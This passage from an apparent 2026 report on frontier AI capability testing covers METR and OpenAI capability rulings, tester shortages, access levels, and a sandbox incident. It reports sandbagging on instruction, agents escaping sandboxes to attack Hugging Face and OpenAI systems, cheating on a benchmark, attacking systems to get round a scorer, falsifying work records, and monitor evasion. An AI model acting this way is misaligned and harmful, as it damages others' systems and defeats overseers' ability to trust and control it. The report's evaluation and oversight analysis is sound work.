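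METR had no such range for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, because its 38 hardest software tasks didn't yield an upper bound. It judged from other evidence that the model probably couldn't automate long research projects. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and its results were consistent with progress roughly in line with the existing trend. A small amount of further evidence from Anthropic also supported this judgement. METR added that it would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer to make a more confident assessment.

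Arguing from a trend is reasonable, but it is least reliable when a model jumps above the trend, which is also when an accurate assessment matters most. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had performed far above AISI's trend for security tasks. If Mythos 5 had made a similar jump on long research projects, the tests might not have shown it, because the model solved most of their tasks.

METR's review of Mythos 5.1 depended still more on the developer. It used 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic and the company's answers to METR's questions. With that many scores, a reviewer can check whether the new model is ahead everywhere or only in a few areas, and whether the company's conclusions follow from its results. But the reviewer can't easily tell whether the company used a poor scaffold or stopped its tests too early, since either mistake would lower the scores before METR saw them.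 Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own, which is good evidence that Anthropic reasoned sensibly from its data but much weaker evidence that the data were right.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution. It had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level, but it couldn't rule it out. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities, the next level up, in its model Astra. By 1 September it had settled on "Critical", and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

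A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts tested Astra on real software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

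The first target was a widely used web browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The second target was the *kernel*, or core, of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain privileges it shouldn't have had.

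This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks, even at its lowest reasoning effort. But OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included information about those flaws. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

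The results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

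Irregular's failures don't invalidate the successes in OpenAI's laboratory, but they are relevant to whether the evidence covered "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI's detailed demonstrations covered one browser and one operating system, and the company had to judge whether these and the other results were enough. Reasonable experts could have waited for a few more targets. But each success took the model less than two days, so waiting would probably only have delayed the safeguards.

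OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI planned to first give a group of testers access for advanced security work, then extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Astra's biology tests

OpenAI's biology ruling for the same model rests on evidence that is much less direct. For the High level, the company asks whether a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It gives the model four written tests of laboratory knowledge and compares its scores with experts' scores. Because Astra refuses many such questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

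| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold, but the third gets there only because of the adjustment. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly, and the adjustment credits it with the 16 it refused. To reach the threshold of 48, it would have had to get at least 10 of those 16 right. This seems likely, since it was right on 38 of the other 44, or 86%. The adjustment is sensible, but OpenAI goes too far in calling the result a "conservative upper bound on performance". It corrects only for refusals,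 so better prompts or tools could still produce a higher score.

As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and it says laboratory trials may eventually change this conclusion. It believes two of the three tests above the threshold may be saturated and is considering retiring them. The trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made clear that beating experts on written questions doesn't show that novices would succeed in the laboratory.

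For the Critical level, OpenAI asks whether a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without human help. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. In one, the model predicted how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. Astra was further from the threshold on the other three tests. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical".

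This kind of inference from failure needs the most support. In the same system card, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability and warns that further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more. It calls the thresholds for the new tests difficult to set and bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. To check for the common problem of refusals lowering scores, OpenAI also ran a version of the model without refusal training. That version scored about the same as the ordinary one on the three new tests, so refusals don't explain the low scores.

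Sandbagging is harder to exclude. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, the model succeeded. This result shows only that Astra can hide its ability when told to, and OpenAI found no sign that it had done so in the biology tests. But the result also means OpenAI can't use its monitoring to prove that the model was trying.

A low score may be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, as an older test that OpenAI is retiring shows. The model received five candidate proteins and had to find the ones that bind to a target, without being told that there was always exactly one. Astra scored 0%. A model that named one candidate at random would have been right about 20% of the time, so the zero probably had more to do with how many candidates Astra chose than with a lack of biological knowledge. Some earlier versions of Astra had worked out that there was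 only one correct answer because a setting in the test environment contained "single_true".

The evidence better supports a comparison between models. Astra's scores on the Critical-level tests were mostly close to those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes a large jump in these abilities unlikely. The same was true of the next model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change".

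### A ruling on AI research that changed in 75 days

OpenAI's third category is AI self-improvement, its term for models that speed up AI research. In September, OpenAI ruled that GPT-6 Astra was below High in this category. One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra found 78% of them, below OpenAI's indicative threshold. With so few bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 91%, so luck could put a model on either side of a threshold in that range.

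OpenAI had recently replaced its previous tests. One was close to saturation, and another turned out to contain problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. The new tests are more realistic, but OpenAI acknowledges that some have limits. For example, a model that speeds up the training of a very small language model hasn't shown that it can design and carry out a full-scale training run.

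On 17 November, 75 days after the first ruling, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reached the opposite result for the next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ruling that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for self-improvement, and credits OpenAI with "admitting this rather than dodging". The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remains below High.

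The change may well reflect real progress between the two models. But the ruling of "below High" was out of date within eleven weeks, during which the company's researchers were using stronger models. Anyone who relies on such a ruling needs to know how far below the threshold the model was and how soon the next model is likely to follow.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds *critical capability levels* and sets lower alert thresholds on its tests to warn it when a model is getting close to one. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document.

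In April 2026 Google updated its policy to version 3.1. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version adds *tracked capability levels*, which call for an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. One of these levels, listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances.

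Intermediate levels reduce the pressure on any single ruling, because a company can respond to a model in the uncertain range without declaring it dangerous. Companies still need an upper bound, however. Google must show that a model above the alert threshold is below the critical level, which is harder than showing it for a model that fails every test. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, so in autumn 2026 the three companies had reached three different conclusions about their own research.

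### Which claims developers still make with confidence

| Field | Claims with strong support | Claims that remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Leading models do better than most experts on several written tests of laboratory problems | How much they help novices in a laboratory, and whether they could help experts create new threats |
| Cybersecurity | Leading models can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and build working attacks | How many well-protected systems they could break into |
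| AI research | Agents can complete many well-defined research tasks | Whether AI has sped up research as a whole enough to cross a threshold |

The differences come largely from how easily people can check success. An attack on a browser either gains control or doesn't, and OpenAI's experts could see the result within two days. They could also test the dangerous ability itself, because attacking a browser in a laboratory harms nobody. In biology, nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone make a real weapon, so developers use harmless stand-ins, and even those take weeks in a laboratory. AI research tasks are easy to observe, but the threshold concerns the speed of progress. Nobody knows how fast the developer would have moved without AI.

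In all three fields, the well-supported claims are about what models can do. Developers still make confident claims about what a model can't do, but mostly for smaller models that they can compare with a stronger one. For frontier models, they have begun to word such claims more carefully, as in Anthropic's "with some uncertainty".

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

Critics argued in 2025 that companies' reports mostly failed to support their claims of safety, and their first complaint was about the reasoning. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or clearly beat experts on most of its biology tests, but concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It didn't explain why those scores fell short of the threshold, or what score would have changed its conclusion. Google ruled that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area and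 shared the results of six multiple-choice tests, without any human scores for comparison. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already broken into two of them.

The other complaint was about elicitation. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for an upgraded Claude Sonnet 3.5 (often called Sonnet 3.6) on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the difference between the two teams' results was ten times the apparent progress between the two models. Google's score on its only test of AI research ability at the time also changed with the testing method. Google first reported about 0.15 from single attempts, and later recalculated the score as about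 0.72 by allowing several.

These examples show that a reader couldn't have relied on the published number, and that a company can be wrong by a wide margin without knowing it. They don't prove that any of the models was dangerous. A score of 0.51 might also have been below Anthropic's threshold.

The complaint about reasoning is less fair to recent reports, at least OpenAI's. The Astra system card gives a threshold for each biology test and describes which experts it came from and where it is weak. The GPT-6.2 card has separate headings for the tests that OpenAI used to judge each threshold and for "additional informational assessments", so readers can more easily tell which results a ruling depends on. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the card's exploratory tests, such as Bio-Probe, in which the model has to predict the results of 21 unpublished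 experiments.

The complaint about elicitation is still valid. A developer can name the scaffold and the number of attempts in a system card, but readers can't tell what a better team would have achieved. Finding out takes a second team with access to the model, as in the RE-Bench case.

### Acting as if the model had crossed the threshold

The companies' best reply is that they often don't need an exact measurement, because a developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex. A better test might have shown that either model was below the threshold, but that result would not have made the public safer.

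A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards and *L* the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*p* > *C*/*L*

If safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm, they are worthwhile when the probability is above 2%. The company can then stop measuring, because it would make the same decision at 20% as at 80%. But if the safeguards cost 30 units, the probability has to be above 60%, and the company needs a much better estimate. The reply is therefore strongest when safeguards cost little, as Anthropic found with the ASL-3 safeguards.

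Safeguards have greater drawbacks at higher levels. In cybersecurity, the same work can help defenders and attackers, so strict safeguards block both. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of defenders' requests for a working demonstration of a flaw with the standard safeguards, and 92% with the looser ones in the Daybreak Blue programme. Defenders outside the programme therefore lose nearly all of this help. Some safeguards may be impossible for a company to provide, whatever it spends. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

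Precaution also leaves the developer having to show that the model doesn't belong one level higher. Once OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, it no longer has to show that the model can't help novices, but it does have to show that the model doesn't need the safeguards for Critical. That is a claim about novel threats and expert users, for which the tests are newer and the thresholds more tentative. The difficult measurement can also shift to another model, as when Anthropic took the precaution with Opus 4 but still had to show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

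Precautionary rulings are also easy to misread, because other developers and governments can't tell from the label whether a model that a company "treats as High" actually is High. If they take every such label as proof of danger, they may become sceptical when later evidence turns out to be weak. They may also dismiss the label as mere caution and ignore a ruling like the one on Astra's cyber abilities, for which OpenAI had demonstrated attacks.

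The reply is weakest for AI research. A company can filter what the public asks about viruses, but much of the danger from automated research comes from the company's own use of its models, which also helps it stay ahead of competitors. Treating a model as if it had crossed this threshold means monitoring that use closely and sometimes working more slowly. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz welcomes these steps but doesn't expect them to be enough "if it mattered most". To judge whether they are enough, OpenAI would have to know how well the model could evade its monitors, and the company reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades them better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

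## The people, time and equipment that testing needs

A test result depends on who ran the test, how long they had, which version of the model they could use and whether their computers could safely contain it. Developers decide all of these things for their own tests and most of them for outside testers, who can usually study an unreleased model only on the developer's terms.

### What one evaluation takes

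METR says its staff begin work on a time horizon estimate by setting up access to the model. If the developer hasn't released it, they have to restrict who can use it and sort out any unfamiliar behaviour in the connection. If the model has open weights, they need a company that will run it correctly and, because METR's tasks are private, keep none of the data.

Next, while choosing a scaffold on the practice tasks, testers fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They keep the practice tasks separate from the ones that count towards the result. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, explains that testers who tune their methods on the test tasks may overestimate the model.

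The roughly 1,000 runs that follow should take about a day, but in practice the system that runs the tasks breaks down, or a task needs repair, and staff have to start again. Several people then check any runs flagged for reward hacking and decide whether to change the scores. The process takes one or two weeks, and the runs are such a small part of it that faster computers alone would save little time.

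METR can't do this for every important model. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, so a missing estimate doesn't mean that METR considers a model weak. The one or two weeks also don't include writing the tasks and timing people on them, which costs more as the tasks get longer.

The AI Security Institute tries to save effort by testing in tiers. A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to the next.

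| Tier | Work involved | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some testing by experts | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, possibly an uplift trial | Several weeks |

In this system, a false negative in the light tier can end testing before anyone has tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. The institute says that light tests have low accuracy and that how far they can replace the higher tiers is an open question. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on buffer overflows before Google's researchers built a better scaffold, and a result like that could wrongly reassure a tester. Even the top tier leaves little time for a trial like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions.

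### The skills a testing team needs

The hospital test from the start of this report would need security specialists to work out what the criminals can't do for themselves and to recognise a real takeover. Software engineers would build the replica network and keep many copies of the model running at once. A statistician would decide how many programs and attempts the test needs, and would make sure that five flaws in one program aren't counted as five independent tasks.

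Tests that seem automatic also need subject experts. At the AI Security Institute, experts write the marking guides that AI graders use, and staff check the graders' scores against those of human experts. Experts also question models directly, but this takes so much effort that they usually try each scenario only once. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists such questioning by experts as one of three kinds of outside help, alongside independent evaluations and reviews of the company's methods.

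The detailed threat models used in testing often depend on highly sensitive information about ways to cause harm and the people who might use them. Governments hold much of this information and can share it with their own testers who have the necessary clearance. A private group may be better at eliciting a model's abilities but still not know which abilities a particular attacker lacks.

Few people have several of these skills. An older job advertisement from METR lists desirable extras such as experience in cybersecurity or fraud, in running many AI agents across many computers, and in working at a leading AI company. Someone with that background could probably also get a job building the models.

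### Enough money, too few candidates

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, would like its team to be many times larger. She says METR can raise the money but can't find enough suitable people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, puts METR's staff at 35.

METR's pay is high for a nonprofit. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, its undated advertisement for people to run evaluations, offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. The older advertisement offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The jobs differ, so the figures don't show how fast pay has risen.

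METR, which has 35 staff, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks in its work at Anthropic. Keeping a team of that size at each of four companies all year would take ten people, more than a quarter of its staff. Even at the top of the advertised range, their salaries would total only about $5 million a year, which supports Barnes's view that recruitment is a harder problem than funding.

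Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes calling METR and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build benchmarks quickly enough, respond to developers' safety claims, and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request.

Governments have had some success recruiting people to test models. The AI Security Institute began building its team in November 2023 and soon described it as one of the largest of its kind in the world. By then it had published results for four large models and tested several others before release.

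The shortage is hard to fix without weakening testers' independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditing in either direction. The waiting periods would reduce conflicts of interest, but they would also temporarily keep some of the best-qualified candidates out of auditing. The paper suggests that organisations could form consortia or subcontract, which would at least let several teams share scarce specialists such as virologists.

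### Days where testers once had weeks

In late July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Some earlier testing periods were also short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

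The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a tailored scaffold or rerun failed tests. These testers can find obvious problems, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model lacks abilities that take work to draw out.

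Longer testing delays the release and takes up the time of staff who have to support the testers. The model may also change during the 20 days, so that the testers study a different version from the one released. A developer could reduce this problem by giving testers early versions and letting them repeat their most important tests on the final one.

A slow connection can waste much of the time testers get. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other groups, and that sharing limits how much they can use the model. Suppose a team wants to make 1,000 runs of 5 million tokens each over a connection that allows 1 million tokens a minute. The runs would take about three and a half days if the team had the connection to itself, but two weeks if it shared equally with three other teams. With 50 million tokens per run, the larger budget in AISI's security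 tests, the runs would take about five weeks even without sharing.

A testing team that is short of time can do fewer runs or stop each run earlier. Fewer runs make the estimate less precise, which the team can report as a wider interval. Stopping early may hide an ability altogether, and an interval calculated from the shortened runs would not show that. A few long runs on the most important tasks are usually better for finding dangerous abilities than many short ones.

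Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says both complaints arise because companies give access voluntarily. Testers therefore have to "stay on their good side", Chan told Axios. METR, for example, uses free tokens from companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company could withdraw the tokens without giving a reason.

### The price of an unpublished flaw

Test material can also be expensive. Clients asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, told Axios that EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about such flaws on the exploit market, where a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

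At those prices, replacing the 40 old programs in the hospital example with 40 unpublished flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million. Each flaw would also stop being useful for testing once a software maker found and published it. A tester that kept a flaw secret to protect the benchmark would leave the software's users exposed.

One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would save money, but the test would run on other people's systems rather than in a laboratory. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on flaws published after the model's training data ended. This approach seems better for most purposes, and the flaws are free. But the test has to be rebuilt for each new generation of models, and it works only if the model can't look up the answers.

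### When a model under test got out

A *sandbox* is an isolated computer environment that limits what a model can do to the outside world. Testers need a strong sandbox when testing for dangerous abilities, partly because they often remove the safeguards that would stop a public version of the model from using those abilities. The harder they try to draw out the model's full ability, the more they depend on the sandbox.

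In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of their isolated environments during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they gained internet access and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release. The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

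The models were trying to do well on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed through an unauthorized channel. The agents rarely gave up. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject them, so they kept attacking other systems to find a way around the scorer.

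When a test becomes too easy for current models, testers can add tasks that those models fail. Some of these tasks may be impossible, and an agent that keeps trying to solve an impossible task may start looking for solutions in places it has no permission to access. Testers can reduce this risk by checking that every task has a solution and by letting the agent report without penalty that it is stuck.

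The incident also made the test less informative. OpenAI's scorer didn't check whether an agent had found its answer in the intended way, so a pass in these runs was poor evidence of the skill being tested. The break-in was much better evidence that the models could attack real systems, although nobody had planned it as a test.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. In early July, after an outage, security staff closed some of the routes and testing resumed, but the leaders handling that response didn't know how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing its source.

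Other companies have had this problem too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded dozens of cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions across the major AI companies, and that METR says Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. OpenAI had described a separate case the day before it disclosed its role at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

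OpenAI has since promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring. These measures make tests slower and more expensive. They may also make some tests less realistic, since a model without internet access can't look up documentation as an attacker's model could. These drawbacks are worth accepting in tests of hacking, because testing without such measures puts other people's systems at risk.

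Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the incident that outside testing should start during training, because harm can now begin before a model is released to the public. The internal model supports his argument, because a programme that tested only models awaiting release would never have examined that model.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI gave outsiders limited access to examine the incident. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning. Almost all of this material came from the week of 7 to 13 July.

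They found that the attack was much larger than people had thought. About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised channel, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own work. More than 7% of the records contained false output that the agents had produced deliberately. The false outputs were trial attempts and easy to notice, and the investigators didn't see agents successfully alter the original records. But testers rely on such records to tell real successes from reward hacking, so they need to store them where the model can't access them.

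The agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It left out how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The main public evidence on those questions is OpenAI's account, which the investigators didn't see before it was published. Even if all their findings are correct, the investigators could still be unable to say whether the next test would be safe.

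Within that scope, the investigators noted in the report anything OpenAI removed that was important to the conclusions. A few months later, METR had far less freedom to publish its evidence from Anthropic. Companies may find it easier to be open about an incident that is already public than about research methods that competitors could copy.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A stronger sandbox deals with the security problem, but misaligned strategies could also appear in ordinary work outside a test.

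### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, according to what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What testers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Its answers and written reasoning, with the option of versions without refusals or filters | Basic facts about training, safeguards and the company's own test results | Whether it has fairly obvious dangerous abilities |
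| AL2 | Fine-tuning and the probability of each possible next token | How the company ran its own tests | Whether further training reveals more ability, with more precise estimates |
| AL3 | Its internal signals and full control over how fine-tuning works | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | Whether the company's results hold up, with the best chance of finding hidden abilities |

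All three levels include at least 20 business days of testing, so the one-week tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 didn't meet even the lowest level. The levels describe what a company allows, not how good the testers are, so an inexperienced team with AL3 could miss something that a good team would find with AL1.

The probabilities available at AL2 help most with rare behaviour, because testers can use them to directly calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare harmful answers relies on such probabilities.

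Fine-tuning is probably the most valuable addition at AL2. In AISI's sandbagging contest, it helped the blue team more than probes did, and probes require AL3. A developer that can make only one improvement to outside testers' access should therefore add fine-tuning and give them enough time to use it, though better probes could change that advice.

At the time of the January 2026 proposal, no outside tester appeared to have had AL3 access to a leading company's closed model. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements. They thought companies could provide AL2 access, because companies had already offered parts of it separately. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government testers details of their safeguards and several versions to attack.

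METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes another improvement in outside access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. This access partly addressed Hobbhahn's complaint, because METR could examine models before the companies had decided to release them.

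Testers with access still have to trust the company, which could show them a different model from the one it uses or leave out an embarrassing result. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate scale, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, that ranks audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They place the best current practice at AAL-1. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, and they don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

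### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving testers more access. A tester who sees enough token probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design. A tester given a version that doesn't refuse requests could misuse it, or criminals could steal it from the tester. People who test models for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Providing better access also takes staff time, often just before a release, when the company has the least to spare.

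Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers fine-tune the model remotely. It can also record everything they do, give them accounts that expire, or invite them to examine sensitive documents on site. These precautions protect the model's weights and the company's documents better than they protect ideas, because testers will remember any useful training method they learn about.

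A company also has to weigh the risk of a leak against the risk of missing a dangerous ability. For a small update to an old model, AL1 may be enough. The case for AL2 is much stronger when a model may have crossed a capability threshold, because a company that refuses fine-tuning denies outsiders one of their best methods. The company could do the fine-tuning itself, but outsiders would then have to trust its work.

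### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely those employees can speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

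The researchers disagree with OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but gave no further details. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

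OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets, even with a trusted investigator. But the researchers fear that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, employees may tell the next investigator less, including things OpenAI would have been happy to share. A written agreement before each investigation, saying what staff may discuss and whom to ask when they're unsure, would protect the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

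## Whether the gap widens as models grow more capable

More testers and better access would help developers check their current models, but the models will have changed by the time those improvements arrive. A stronger model can do more things that need checking and may be harder to measure, though it can also help with the testing. Knowing what has been making models stronger helps in judging which effect is larger.

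### Computing power is no longer a good guide

Developers train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems, write working code and behave as an assistant. For years, companies improved their models mainly by using more computing power for pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a shift toward reinforcement learning. OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, but soon retired the model. Its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models gained far more from reinforcement learning applied to existing pretrained models.

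The amount of computing power used to train a model is a less reliable guide to its abilities than it used to be. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, points out that laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for requiring extra safety measures. A regulator who relied on that threshold alone could miss some of the world's strongest models.

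### What scale predicts well

Computing power does predict *loss*, a model's average error in predicting text after pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The average over a long text is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity.

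As computing power *C* grows, loss falls along a curve called a power law:

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

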